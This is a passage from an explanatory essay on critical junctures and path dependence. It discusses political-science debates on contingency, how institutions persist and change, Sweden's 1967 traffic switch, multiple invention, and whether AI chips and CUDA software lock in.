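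They also treat time inconsistently. In the formula, T₁ is the wait until the outcome, but in discussing the fall of Germany's Weimar Republic, they compare a one-month juncture with the twelve years the Nazi regime lasted. A juncture whose outcome arrives at once and lasts for a century would score very differently under the two readings. The duration of the outcome is more useful for questions about lock-in.

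The German case rests on *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, the historian Henry Turner's account of January 1933. Turner argues that by then antecedent conditions had ruled out a return to full democracy, but a military regime was still possible. The army could have kept order, many of its officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. About a dozen people made the decisions that mattered. Turner concluded from documents, many of them previously unavailable, that these people were free to decide as they liked and were not acting for powerful interests behind the scenes.

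Capoccia and Kelemen's other example is the gradual transformation of the European Union's treaties into something like a constitution. They compare two possible junctures. The first is the decision to include Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome, the Union's founding treaty. The article allowed any national court to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. It gave national judges an ally, people bringing lawsuits a way to challenge domestic policy, and the European Court a steady supply of cases with which to extend its authority. The second is a pair of rulings from 1963 and 1964, which established that individuals can rely on European law directly and that it takes precedence over national law.

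They judge Article 177 to be far more critical than the rulings. National courts and governments accepted the new doctrines only gradually, over about 16 years. The Court also had a continuing interest in such doctrines and plenty of cases in which to announce them, so if it hadn't done so in 1963 and 1964, it might well have done so later. Article 177 could easily have been left out of the treaty.

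The comparison is persuasive, but it undermines their advice to concentrate on powerful people. A low-level German customs official suggested Article 177. The governments had the power to include it, but they didn't foresee its effects and so didn't know they were choosing between two futures. In that respect, their best example of a juncture resembles one of Arthur's small events.

### Openings, and what people do with them

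In *What is a Critical Juncture?*, Soifer (2009) distinguishes two kinds of condition, because weak constraints alone do not produce any particular outcome, and returns to them in a 2012 article. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints, making change possible. Productive conditions operate while those constraints are loose and determine what the change will be and how countries come to differ.

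Suppose landowners in an imaginary country have always vetoed labour laws. The permissive condition is that they lose the veto. The productive condition is that some party needs workers' votes. The combinations lead to four different results:

| | A party needs workers' votes | No party needs workers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Landowners have lost their veto** | The party writes a new labour law. If the law lasts, this was a critical juncture. | An opening exists but nobody uses it, and the old arrangement may return. |
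| **Landowners keep their veto** | The party wants a new law but can get only minor adjustments. | Nothing changes. |

The table helps to separate why a law could change from why it changed in a particular direction, which accounts of a crisis often merge. The law could change that year because the veto was gone, and it changed in the workers' favour because the party needed votes. The loss of the veto alone would not explain why a neighbouring country, where landowners lost power in the same year, banned unions by law.

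Dan Slater and Erica Simmons use the term "critical antecedents" for differences between countries that exist before a shared juncture and combine with what people do during it to produce the long-run result. The term is narrower than antecedent conditions because many earlier features of a country don't affect how it later diverges from others.

James Robinson's study of the colonisation of the Americas, which Collier and Munck describe, has the same structure. The arrival of Europeans was a single shock, but Britain was a constitutional monarchy while Spain and Portugal had absolute rulers, and some regions had much denser indigenous populations than others. Robinson argues that these differences led the colonisers to build different institutions, which then put North America and Spanish America on different economic paths. He traces the differences between the European monarchies to the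 fall of the western Roman Empire, so the legacy of one juncture can be an antecedent condition of another.

### Did choices or prior conditions make the difference?

The main disagreement in this field is about critical antecedents, the conditions that precede a juncture and help shape its outcome. If the countries being compared differed in the relevant way beforehand, the juncture may only have revealed a divergence that was already settled.

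James Mahoney takes the strongest position in favour of contingency. In the passages that *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) reproduces, he says that path dependence must begin with events that prior historical conditions cannot explain. Capoccia requires only that people could realistically have chosen otherwise and that a different choice would have mattered, and he accepts that earlier conditions limit the options. A choice can meet this standard even if people had understandable reasons for making it.

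Other researchers have in practice explained outcomes mostly by conditions that existed before the juncture. Lipset and Rokkan wrote of "decisions" at crucial moments in European history, but Capoccia and Kelemen note that they mostly analysed social structure and said little about how anyone decided. Collier and Collier thought that some junctures allow "considerable discretion" while others follow closely from what came before. In Latin America, they found that the form of labour incorporation corresponded substantially to the landowners' earlier position, though they did not claim that this position determined it. David Collier still treats contingency as something for each study to investigate, not as part of the definition. Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts similarly distinguish "generative" junctures, where choices matter more, from "activating" ones, where antecedent conditions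 do.

Roberts (2017) recalls in *Pitfalls and Opportunities* that he set out in the 1990s to explain how the debt crisis and free-market reforms had affected Latin American party systems. His first draft attributed the differences between countries to the kind of party system each had before the crisis. As events unfolded, he came to think the decisive factor was who carried out the reforms. In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives led the reforms and a major left-wing party opposed them. Voters who disliked the reforms could support that party, and the party system remained fairly stable. In Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, populist or centre-left parties adopted the reforms. Opponents had no established party to turn to, and mass protests and new political movements followed.

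This is reasonable evidence for contingency, because Roberts considered the opposite explanation and abandoned it. But it is not conclusive, because earlier conditions may have influenced whether a left-wing party was in office or in opposition when the reforms came. David Waldner, another contributor to Collier and Munck's book, calls this the problem of backdoor paths, in which some earlier factor causes both the supposed juncture and the supposed legacy. In the labour case, weak landowners might have made it easier for a government to mobilise workers and also, by a separate route, made later regimes less stable. Mobilisation and instability would then occur together even if the government's treatment of the unions had no lasting effect.

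It is easier to find evidence that prior conditions were not enough to produce an outcome than evidence that a choice was free. Stathis Kalyvas studied why Catholic political parties formed in much of nineteenth-century Europe. According to Capoccia's summary, France had the right social conditions for such a party, but none emerged. Where the parties formed, neither the Church nor conservative politicians had wanted them, and they arose by accident from the moves each side made against anticlerical liberals. So neither social conditions alone nor the wishes of the most powerful people can explain the pattern.

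Collier is right that nobody should assume contingency before looking at a case. The definition can still require contingency, as long as researchers are prepared to find that a famous upheaval does not qualify. If earlier conditions had already fixed the result, people's choices had no more influence during the upheaval than at other times, so it was not a critical juncture by Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, even if major changes happened during it.

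### Can anyone recognise a juncture before its results are known?

Critics complain that researchers find critical junctures by starting with an important outcome and working backwards to something dramatic. If the rule is "no legacy, no critical juncture", then the claim that critical junctures have lasting legacies is true by definition and explains nothing. Researchers must also wait to see whether a legacy lasts. Collier and Collier were writing roughly half a century after most of the events they studied. Roberts published 20 years after he began, and Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman still thought it too early to say that the party systems he described would last.

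García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019) observe in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* that when a researcher calls an event a critical juncture for some outcome, it is hard to know exactly what the researcher means. They propose the term "critical event" for an event that is both contingent and causally important.

They imagine many possible versions of the same history. An event is contingent if it was not to be expected, which they measure by the share of those histories in which it does not happen. It is necessary to the extent that the outcome fails to occur without it, and sufficient to the extent that the outcome follows from it even when other circumstances change. A critical event must be well above 50 percent on at least one of these two scales and well above zero on both.

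Article 177 can illustrate this, with invented figures. If the negotiators leave it out in 70 of 100 plausible histories, its contingency is 70 percent. If Europe fails to acquire constitution-like law in 80 percent of the histories without the article, the article is 80 percent necessary. If Europe acquires such law in 60 percent of the histories with the article, it is 60 percent sufficient. With these values, the article qualifies as a critical event. Hitler's birth in 1889 was necessary for the Nazi regime as we know it but far from sufficient, so it does not qualify.

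This makes a claim about a juncture much easier to dispute, since a critic can say which percentage looks wrong. It also allows for a rival explanation in which many small, unsurprising causes pushed in the same direction and no single event was critical. But the percentages describe imaginary histories, so they are only as good as the researcher's judgement about what was plausible. The method clarifies what it means to call an event critical, but researchers can use it only after the outcome has happened.

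Capoccia and Kelemen's approach comes closer to an answer because part of it does not depend on the result. A researcher can tell whether a choice was open at the time from records of what decision-makers discussed, which options they rejected and how close the vote was. These records exist for near misses as well as for great changes. To keep the alternatives realistic, the researcher should consider only options available to the people involved and avoid predicting so far ahead that everything else would have changed too.

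Researchers can collect some of this evidence as events happen. *Spotting Social Change In Real Time* describes a proposal from Berkeley's Haas business school to run surveys and experiments during possible junctures, including those that turn out not to be critical. Boas adds that even limited hindsight can rule a juncture out. If a change is gradual or takes the same form in every country, the claim that a juncture set those countries on different paths is already doubtful.

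## What keeps an outcome in place and how it comes undone

A choice made during a critical juncture has lasting effects only if something holds the result in place. In the simplest case, the result lasts because nobody wants to be the first to abandon it.

Suppose 100 firms use the same system for exchanging orders, and each gets a benefit of 15 from it. If they all used a newer system, each would get 18. A firm that switched alone would get only 8, because it would have nobody to exchange orders with. Switching also costs each firm 2, so a firm that switched alone would end up with 6, and no firm does this. If all 100 switched together, each would end up with 16, one more than it has now.

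If moving costs each firm 4 instead of 2, even a joint move leaves it with only 14, so staying is better. In both cases, an observer would see 100 firms using a system that none would choose if starting afresh. This can be a remediable error only in the first case, where moving costs 2, and only if someone can organise the move for less than 1 per firm.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the firms plan. If these benefits cover five years and the firms plan for ten, the benefit of staying doubles to 30 and the benefit of moving together doubles to 36. Moving still costs 4, so moving together is better again, by 32 to 30.

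Once enough firms have moved, the rest will follow. Suppose 10 points of the benefit from either system depend on how many other firms use it, so the last firm on the old system would get only 5. If moving costs 2, the next firm gains by following once 45 have moved, and so does every firm after it. If only 30 move, the rest stay. The sociologist Jürgen Beyer (2005), in *Pfadabhängigkeit ist nicht gleich Pfadabhängigkeit!* ("Not all path dependence is alike"), describes a model by Ulrich Witt with such a threshold. Luck may carry a slightly better technology to the threshold while a much better one falls short.

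Expectations can also move everyone to the new system. Beyer's example is the compact disc. People hotly disputed its advantages over vinyl records at first, but record companies made clear they would stick with it, and the belief that it would become the standard helped make it the standard. Such a move isn't always an improvement. If moving costs 4 but every firm expects the others to move, each firm moves too, because it prefers 14 on the new system to 5 alone on the old one, and they all end up worse off than before.

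### Why political arrangements may be harder to leave

The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is unusually prone to increasing returns. He starts by contrasting an employee with an annoying boss, who can look for another job, with a citizen who dislikes a law but still has to obey it.

One reason is that political goals usually need many people to act together. Someone thinking of joining a new party wants to know whether enough others will join, and founding the party takes money and effort before it can support itself. An established organisation has already solved both problems. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had each, at some point since the 1830s, enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that for groups open to one sex. Of the 40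 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold about a century later. So large associations can last a long time, but 32 of the 58 had dropped below the threshold. Without a similar count for companies, the figures can't show that politics is harder to change than business.

Politics also has many institutions, meaning rules that bind people whether or not they agree with them. People train for careers, form alliances and make investments that suit the existing rules, so they would lose more if those rules changed.

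Power can reinforce itself too. A group that gains authority can rewrite the rules in its own favour, so a small early advantage may grow. The group's opponents may eventually stop resisting because they expect to lose, and an outsider could easily mistake their silence for consent.

Finally, political feedback is unclear. A firm with a bad product sees its sales fall, but a government with a bad policy has no equivalent signal. A policy's effects may take years to appear and may have several possible causes. People also tend to accept information that fits what they already believe.

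Pierson also answers Liebowitz and Margolis, who argue that someone can usually profit by correcting an error. Nobody can patent a better constitution and collect the returns. Politicians also have short time horizons, because a reform's burdens arrive before the next election and its benefits mostly after it. In 1981 David Stockman, the US budget director, refused to deal with Social Security's long-term finances, saying that he would not spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

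Lock-in is sometimes the purpose of a political rule. Legislators who expect to lose power may make an agency hard for their successors to control, even though this limits their own control as well. A monarch may give parliament power over taxation and make that hard to reverse, because subjects who no longer fear confiscation will invest more.

Beyer reports two objections to applying the idea of increasing returns to institutions in general. Gerard Alexander argues that politicians often gain by revising democratic rules and usually lose little by doing so. The economist Helmut Leipold argues that increasing returns apply only to rules that people have their own reasons to follow, such as speaking a common language or driving on the same side of the road. A taxpayer, unlike a driver, can gain by breaking the rule while everyone else follows it, so tax law needs enforcement.

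These objections weaken Pierson's general claim more than his particular mechanisms. Increasing returns may not explain why people keep paying a tax, but they might keep paying because a group that benefits from the tax controls its enforcement. His case is strongest for rules that can be changed only by a large majority or unanimous vote, since a minority can block a change even if most people would gain from it.

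### Four ways an institution survives

*Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) distinguishes four reasons why people keep an institution going. The table adds some of Beyer's suggestions about how each kind of support can fail.

| What sustains the institution | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Utility: people find that keeping it serves their interests | Moving becomes cheap or very rewarding, or people stop expecting others to stay |
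| Function: it does a job for a larger system | The system's needs change, or side effects stop the institution from doing its job |
| Power: a strong group benefits and defends it | The group breaks up, or its opponents grow stronger |
| Legitimacy: people believe it is right or lawful | Values change, or the rule plainly conflicts with its purpose |

Mahoney illustrates power with William Roy's history of the American corporation. Several chance events around 1830 put state-owned enterprises on the defensive and helped private ones. The new class of business owners then used its influence to promote private enterprise further. To illustrate legitimacy, Mahoney uses Karen Orren's study of American labour law. The young United States adopted English rules based on the relation of master and servant, although these no longer suited the fairly liberal views of its elite. Judges kept applying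 the rules because they regarded them as valid law, and gave them up only when collective bargaining spread in the 1930s.

The right remedy depends on what keeps the outcome in place. A subsidy might persuade firms to replace a standard they keep out of self-interest, but it would not have changed the minds of judges who thought the law bound them.

Mahoney regards functional support as the most durable kind and says that it usually ends through an outside shock. Beyer replies that an institution can also destroy its own support, as when wells in a dry region lower the water table until they run dry. *The Development of Political Institutions* (2021) calls such processes "self-undermining". Beyer's objection is a good one, because it means that an institution may stop serving a purpose even after serving it well for a long time.

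Institutions that depend on each other are harder to change one at a time, because changing one loses the benefits of their working together. But if someone changes one anyway, the others come under pressure to adapt, so the same dependence that made the first change hard can spread it to the others.

### Moving everyone at once

An authority can solve the problem of who switches first by ordering everyone to switch at the same time. Sweden's change to driving on the right shows how much work this can take. A member of parliament had introduced the first bill at least 40 years earlier, but the public opposed the change. By 1963 cross-border traffic was growing quickly, Sweden's neighbours on the mainland all drove on the right, and accident figures suggested that drivers had trouble with the difference.

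According to Baldwin, an American highway official, a six-member commission ran the project with help from technical and safety advisers. Slightly more than half the money went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, and about 40 percent on roads and traffic controls. The government paid nearly all of the cost through a special vehicle tax, so most of the funding did not depend on individual drivers' willingness to pay.

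The authorities had to prepare the new system while people were still using the old one. They painted the new road markings in white and told drivers to obey the yellow ones until the day of the change. They also put up or replaced about 220,000 signs, covering some until the change. The planners decided against practice sessions because, in simulations, drivers who practised driving on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than drivers who had never practised.

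Sweden reduced the cost of switching to right-hand traffic by giving four years' notice. It had 4,020 new buses by the changeover, but more than half replaced vehicles due to retire anyway. Operators withdrew only about 1,000 buses at least a year early. In Stockholm, 15 to 20 percent of the spending was for work the city had postponed until it could build for right-hand traffic. Switching without notice would have forced people to scrap much more working equipment.

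At five o'clock on the morning of Sunday, September 3, 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped at crossings in the first days. The average driver slipped back to the left at least once, but over the first two months fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season. According to MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road*, insurance claims fell by 40 percent and returned to their old level after two years. The government had also lowered speed limits and drivers were probably being more careful, so these declines are poor evidence that driving on the right is safer. But the switch does show that a country can reverse a convention without chaos.

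Nearly two months after the change, 57 percent of Swedes approved of it and 20 percent opposed it. Baldwin acknowledges that some of those who approved may only have been accepting the inevitable. Still, the poll suggests that the large majority against the change in 1955 poorly predicted how people would feel once everyone had switched.

Sweden had advantages that other cases lack. Most of its cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so owners needed little more than new headlamps. The estimated cost was large, but only about 5 percent of the country's annual spending on motor transport. Pierson similarly describes Britain's move to metric units as a modest case, in which switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together. He doubts that governments will often force a change when switching costs are high. Even this modest change remains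 unfinished in Britain, where road signs still give distances in miles.

### Converters, new technologies and subsidies

People can sometimes leave a system without anyone ordering them to, if a converter lets them keep dealing with those who stay. In the example of the 100 firms, a converter that restored half the lost contact would raise a lone mover's benefit from 8 to 13. After paying the moving cost of 2, the firm would be 4 worse off than before instead of 9. If the converter restored more than nine-tenths of the lost contact, a firm would gain by moving alone, so firms could move one by one.

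In the late nineteenth century, American companies built two incompatible systems for supplying electricity. Thomas Edison's direct current worked well in dense districts close to a power station, while alternating current could travel much further. The rotary converter, a machine that could turn alternating current into direct current, let a company supply an existing direct-current district from a distant alternating-current plant without making customers replace their equipment. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn, who wrote about the converter's role in 1988, call such devices gateway technologies.

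The converter helped alternating current win but also made switching less urgent for the remaining users of direct current. A converter can therefore end a contest between two systems long before the losing one goes out of use. The New York utility Con Edison supplied direct current to some Manhattan customers until 2007.

In other cases, a new kind of technology replaces the locked-in one. Beyer points out that several textbook examples of lock-in were already out of date when he wrote. VHS had beaten Betamax, but DVDs were replacing it. Microsoft's early operating system, MS-DOS, had given way to one with icons and windows, though Microsoft still led the market. A company can therefore stay dominant after its locked-in technology is replaced.

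Beyer thought the strongest challengers to QWERTY might be mobile phone number pads and speech recognition. Phones have since mostly replaced the number pad with an on-screen QWERTY keyboard. Touchscreens removed almost every physical constraint on the layout, but users still knew QWERTY.

If one company owns the new system, it may pay people to switch. In the running example, the first firm needs slightly more than 9, and the payment shrinks with each move until the forty-fifth firm needs almost nothing. The payments total about 205, which the owner can recover by charging each of the 100 firms about 2 once they have all moved. Firms that moved without a payment then have about 14, less than the 15 they started with, but a firm that went back alone would get only 5, minus the cost of moving. Unless firms foresee the charge, a subsidised switch can leave them locked in to the new system on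 worse terms than before.

A guarantee could be cheaper. The owner might promise to cover a firm's loss if it moves and the others don't follow. If every firm believes the promise, they all move and the owner pays nothing. But the firms will believe it only if the owner could afford to pay when few of them move.

### Change that leaves the old rule standing

Crouch and Farrell (2002), in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?*, object that researchers often use path dependence so deterministically that they struggle to explain change at all. If institutions stay fixed until a crisis breaks them, researchers have little to study between crises. Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney have instead examined how institutions change gradually.

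Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, describe four types of gradual change. In layering, people add new rules beside the old ones. In drift, the old rules stay the same, but changing circumstances alter their effect. In conversion, people use the old rules for a new purpose, and in displacement they replace them. Which type to expect depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block a change and on how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

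| | Little freedom in applying the rules | Much freedom in applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block changes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block changes** | Displacement | Conversion |

Thelen's example of layering, as Beyer reports it, is a constitution that new laws alter substantially without repealing the original text. Groups too weak to abolish an institution may still be strong enough to add to it. Her example of conversion is vocational training in Germany. Trade unions had little to do with creating the system, but they gained influence over it, reshaped it and became its main supporters.

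Drift requires only that nobody updates a rule. The US Congress left the federal minimum wage at $5.15 an hour from 1997 to 2007, and inflation reduced its purchasing power by more than a fifth. Opponents of a higher minimum wage only had to block an increase, without repealing anything.

These cases make it harder to say whether an institution has persisted. The American minimum wage stayed the same in law for ten years, while inflation reduced what it could buy. A claim of lock-in should therefore name what has lasted, whether that is the rule, its effect or the group that benefits from it.

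### Junctures that settle nothing

Sometimes people make a choice at a critical juncture and nothing holds it in place. Bernhard, in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, argues that a juncture can lead to chronic instability, in which no arrangement lasts long enough to become a legacy. This can be hard to distinguish from Argentina's recurring conflict, which Collier and Collier count as a legacy. The difference is whether the juncture created something that keeps reproducing the conflict or only failed to end it.

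Instability can continue even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose three factions share a country's 12 ministries, and any two of them can rewrite the constitution. If each has four, two can agree to take six each and leave the third with none. The excluded faction can then offer one of the others seven and keep five for itself. The faction now left with none can make a similar offer to the one with five. No division is stable, because two factions can always do better at the expense of the third.

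Switching costs can stop the cycle. Suppose each faction that joins in rewriting the constitution loses the equivalent of three ministries. If the ministries are divided equally, two factions could together gain at most four but would lose six, so the equal division stays in place. A division of six, six and none also stays in place, because the excluded faction and either of the others could together gain at most six ministries, which would only offset the six they lose.

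## When one decision, and not many, settles the outcome

An outcome can be very hard to leave even though no one person chose it. In the running example from Arthur's model, with barriers at 30 and −20, technology A's chance of winning from a lead of d is (d + 20)/50. Suppose the two technologies are level and the next buyer could choose either. Choosing A raises A's chance from 40 to 42 percent, and choosing B lowers it to 38, a difference of 4 percentage points between the two choices. That difference is the same at any other lead between the barriers. The contest takes 600 purchases on average and always ends in lock-in, but every buyer before lock-in has the same influence on the outcome.

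One buyer matters even less when popularity adds less to the payoff. If each earlier adoption adds 0.001 instead of 0.1, the barriers are a hundred times further out, and a single choice shifts A's chance of taking the market by only 0.04 percentage points. One technology still takes the market eventually, after six million purchases on average.

A large buyer can have much more influence. Suppose the barriers are back at 30 and −20, and an army orders 15 units of A before anyone else has bought anything. A's chance rises from 40 to 70 percent. If the army had ordered 15 units of B instead, A's chance would have fallen to 10 percent. The army's choice therefore shifts A's chance by 60 points, as much as the choices of 15 ordinary buyers combined, and the army can make it without persuading any other buyer.

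The order has to come early. If A is already 100 ahead, an order for 15 units of B leaves it 85 ahead, and every later buyer still chooses A. An order for 71 units would bring the lead back inside the barriers, but A would still have a 98 percent chance of winning. To give B an even chance, the army would need to buy 95 units.

### The Paris traffic rule

A government can do more than a large buyer, because it can tell everyone else what to choose. Capoccia and Kelemen use the example of the 1794 keep-right rule in Paris, which came after some years when French traffic had no settled side. Napoleon's conquests then spread the practice to Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and many parts of Spain and Italy.

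Young uses driving in Europe to illustrate a different process, in which conventions grow out of many accumulated precedents. The two accounts are compatible if officials sometimes only write down what most people already do, as they did in the United States. *On The Right Side of the Road* (Weingroff, 2023) reports that travellers in colonial America mostly kept right from the earliest settlements. Wagon drivers often rode the left rear horse or walked on the left of the team, so keeping right let them watch the gap as another wagon passed. Pennsylvania put a keep-right rule in the charter of one turnpike in 1792, and New York applied the rule to all its public highways in 1804. Wagons would probably have kept right even if Pennsylvania's legislators had left the rule out.

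The Paris rule probably changed more than Pennsylvania's did, since French practice was unsettled beforehand. But Denmark had already made driving on the right official in 1793, and if the Paris authorities had done nothing, another French authority might have issued the same rule a few years later.

### Would someone else have made the same choice?

A decision is replaceable if another actor would soon have made the same one. Suppose the navy had been 80 percent likely to place an identical order the next day if the army had not ordered its 15 units of A. Without the army's order, A's chance of winning would have been 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64 percent, so the order added 6 percentage points instead of 30. This is partly why Capoccia and Kelemen rate the European Court's 1963 and 1964 rulings low.

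Arthur quotes Friedrich Engels's view that without Napoleon, someone else would have taken his place. Even if Engels was right, the Paris rule could still have been decisive, because any French conqueror would have brought French traffic rules. Whether a person was replaceable is therefore a separate question from whether a rule was.

Inventions provide the best evidence on replaceability, because when two people independently invent the same thing, we know that either could have been replaced by the other. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter looked for such cases among about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable idea. For 72, or 38 percent of all the inventions,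 more than one had succeeded or come close.

It is often hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's, so he was not an independent backup for Goodyear. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes the stronger claim that almost every significant new technology was invented at nearly the same time by two or more independent teams. Potter's count supports a more modest version. Lemley adds that the exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors.

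Most research is much less likely than the famous inventions to be done independently by someone else. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to count simultaneous discoveries. In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether someone had already beaten them to their current project, and 1.2 percent said yes, which implies about 2.5 percent over the life of a project. Hill and Stein found that 2.9 percent of newly solved protein structures involved independent discovery. If an idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of occurring to someone else, the chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent.

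Clancy explains the difference by arguing that more people work on problems they can see are important. The group of related proteins that attracted the most work received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance of rediscovery is 10 percent instead of 2 or 3, the chance that an idea stays missing for 20 years falls to 12 percent. The least replaceable discoveries should then be those whose importance becomes clear only later. Potter doubts that this is a serious gap, because the 190 inventions include some whose importance people recognised only afterwards. But Potter did not count those separately, and a list of historic inventions leaves out anything that nobody ever found.

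The same reasoning applies to political decisions. Few people compete to make a choice that looks trivial, so if such a choice turns out to matter, it is less likely that someone else would have made it. The customs official who suggested Article 177 is an example.

### The same discovery in a different form

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, go further than Clancy and argue that scientific breakthroughs are inevitable once the right ideas are in place. They treated influential papers as multiple discoveries if they had displaced the same earlier work. This is indirect evidence, because two papers can replace the same predecessor with different findings. Reading the papers is a safer check. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 candidates and found 34 papers that reported an independent simultaneous discovery.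 Another 30 only looked like multiple discoveries, because the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

Even a discovery that was bound to happen can take more than one form. Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 each reworked Kurt Gödel's results about the limits of mathematical proof. Church used a notation for functions, and Turing used an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues accept that Church's framework could have become dominant.

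This matters because lock-in usually applies to a particular version of a technology. Several inventors were working on typewriters in the 1870s and 1880s, so offices would have had typewriters without Sholes. But 40 keys can be arranged in about 8 × 10^47 ways, and nobody else would have arrived at QWERTY.

A short delay can also change who benefits. Without Bell, the world would have had the telephone almost as soon, but someone else would have owned the patent. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's version, and its legal dispute with Bell's company ended in Bell's favour in 1879.

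### Testing what would have happened otherwise

All these judgements depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Historians usually follow the "minimal-rewrite rule" and change as little of the past as possible. For the Paris rule, they could suppose that the officials wrote "left" instead of "right". Supposing that the French Revolution never happened would be a poor test, because it would change almost everything else in Europe too.

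The historian then has to trace the change step by step. A keep-left rule in Paris would have put most of the continent on the left only if Parisian drivers had obeyed it, the rest of France had copied it, French armies had imposed it abroad, and the conquered countries had kept it after the armies left. If each step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all four together would have had a 41 percent chance. So a story can be more likely false than true even when every step in it is plausible.

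García-Montoya and Mahoney also suggest testing the claim by looking for the most similar history in which it fails. Paris might have chosen the left and the continent still ended up on the right, perhaps because wagon drivers found the right more convenient. Or Paris might have chosen the right, but Napoleon lost his early campaigns and the rule stayed in France. Both histories are easy to imagine, so the Paris rule was probably neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for what followed.

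A real case can sometimes stand in for an imagined one, because one country may have made the choice that its neighbour rejected. Britain and Sweden, which Napoleon did not conquer, drove on the left, so driving on the left was workable in Europe. Such comparisons are weaker when the later country knew how the earlier choice had turned out, because its leaders may have adjusted their decision.

### The six conditions

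One decision has lasting consequences when it meets six conditions:

1. Several outcomes were attainable.
2. One actor or a small group chose, and others would not have chosen the same.
3. The choice started a self-reinforcing mechanism.
4. The cost of leaving rose faster than the gain from leaving.
5. No rival or authority could reverse the choice.
6. The effect long outlasted the period of choice.

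A market of many small buyers can meet every condition except that a small group makes the choice, and it will then lock in without any one decision settling the outcome. It is easy to misjudge whether switching is worth it, because rising costs are more visible than rising gains. In Sweden, the cost of switching to driving on the right rose steeply, but growing cross-border traffic also made the switch more valuable, and Sweden went ahead.

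| Condition | QWERTY | The Paris rule |
|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes attainable | Probably. Rival layouts were on sale and QWERTY's early lead was small. | Yes. Britain and Sweden kept left. |
| A small group chose, and others would have chosen differently | Partly. Sholes, his partners and Remington chose the layout, but many others made it the standard. | Doubtful. Officials chose, but Denmark and Pennsylvania had already picked the same side. |
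| Self-reinforcing mechanism | Yes. Offices wanted trained typists, and typists wanted jobs. | Yes. Drivers gain by keeping to the same side as everyone else. |
| Cost of leaving outgrew the gain | Yes. The number of trained typists grew, and no rival layout has shown a large advantage. | Yes, in most places. Traffic grew, and a country that left would have differed from its neighbours. |
| Nobody could reverse it | Doubtful. The US government could have converted its own offices. | No. A government can change sides, as Sweden did. |
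| Effect outlasted the choice | Yes, by more than a century. | Yes, by more than two centuries. |

Whether one decision settled the outcome for QWERTY depends on which outcome one wants to explain. The choice that Sholes, his partners and Remington made was decisive in making the top row begin with those six letters, provided that Remington's machine would have succeeded with another layout too. That is plausible, because typing teachers adapted their method to whatever keyboard Remington sold. The choices of offices, typists and schools explain most of why one layout displaced all the others. The managers of the Typewriter Trust are the small group most likely to have settled that, but it isn't clear how much their merger influenced the companies that adopted QWERTY.

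The Paris rule meets the test for a decisive choice less well than it first appears to. Its effect on the rest of Europe depended on later military campaigns that the officials of 1794 could not have foreseen. The rule also lasted even though it could have been reversed. The governments that took over after Napoleon's defeat could have ordered their traffic back to the left while there were still few vehicles to convert, but most had little reason to do so.

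## Whether AI products, chips and model designs lock in

A company that uses AI depends on a model provider. The provider depends on chips, software written for those chips, and a way of designing models. Any one of these layers could lock in while the others did not. QWERTY met conditions 3 and 4 (a self-reinforcing mechanism, and switching costs that outgrew the gain) partly because rival layouts offered little gain. In AI the possible gain from switching is much larger, since a better or far cheaper model may be only months away.

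### Chips and the software written for them

Training a large AI model takes a huge number of simple calculations, many of which can be done at the same time. Chips for video-game graphics were already good at this, and in 2006 Nvidia, which made such chips, introduced CUDA, a programming platform that let people use them for other work. Developers spent years building AI software on CUDA, which tied many data centres to Nvidia, according to ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) ("Nowhere without CUDA?"). Programmers write software for the chips that data centres own, so data centres keep buying those chips, much as offices bought the typewriters that typists knew.

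Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by the five largest designers and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. The estimates are less reliable as a guide to the trend, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022 but Google only from 2023 and the other designers only from 2024. It therefore overstates Nvidia's early share and would exaggerate any decline since.

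CUDA is still spreading. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Embeds CUDA-X Into Chip Fab Tools, Adding 2-3x Speedups* (2026) reports, from an Nvidia press release, that six suppliers of design software or factory equipment to the chip industry now use Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that academic research papers mention. Mentions of AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival, rose from 251 to 472 in a year, and those of Huawei's main AI chip from 137 to 213, but researchers still usually chose Nvidia. Students who learn on Nvidia's chips then bring that skill to their employers.

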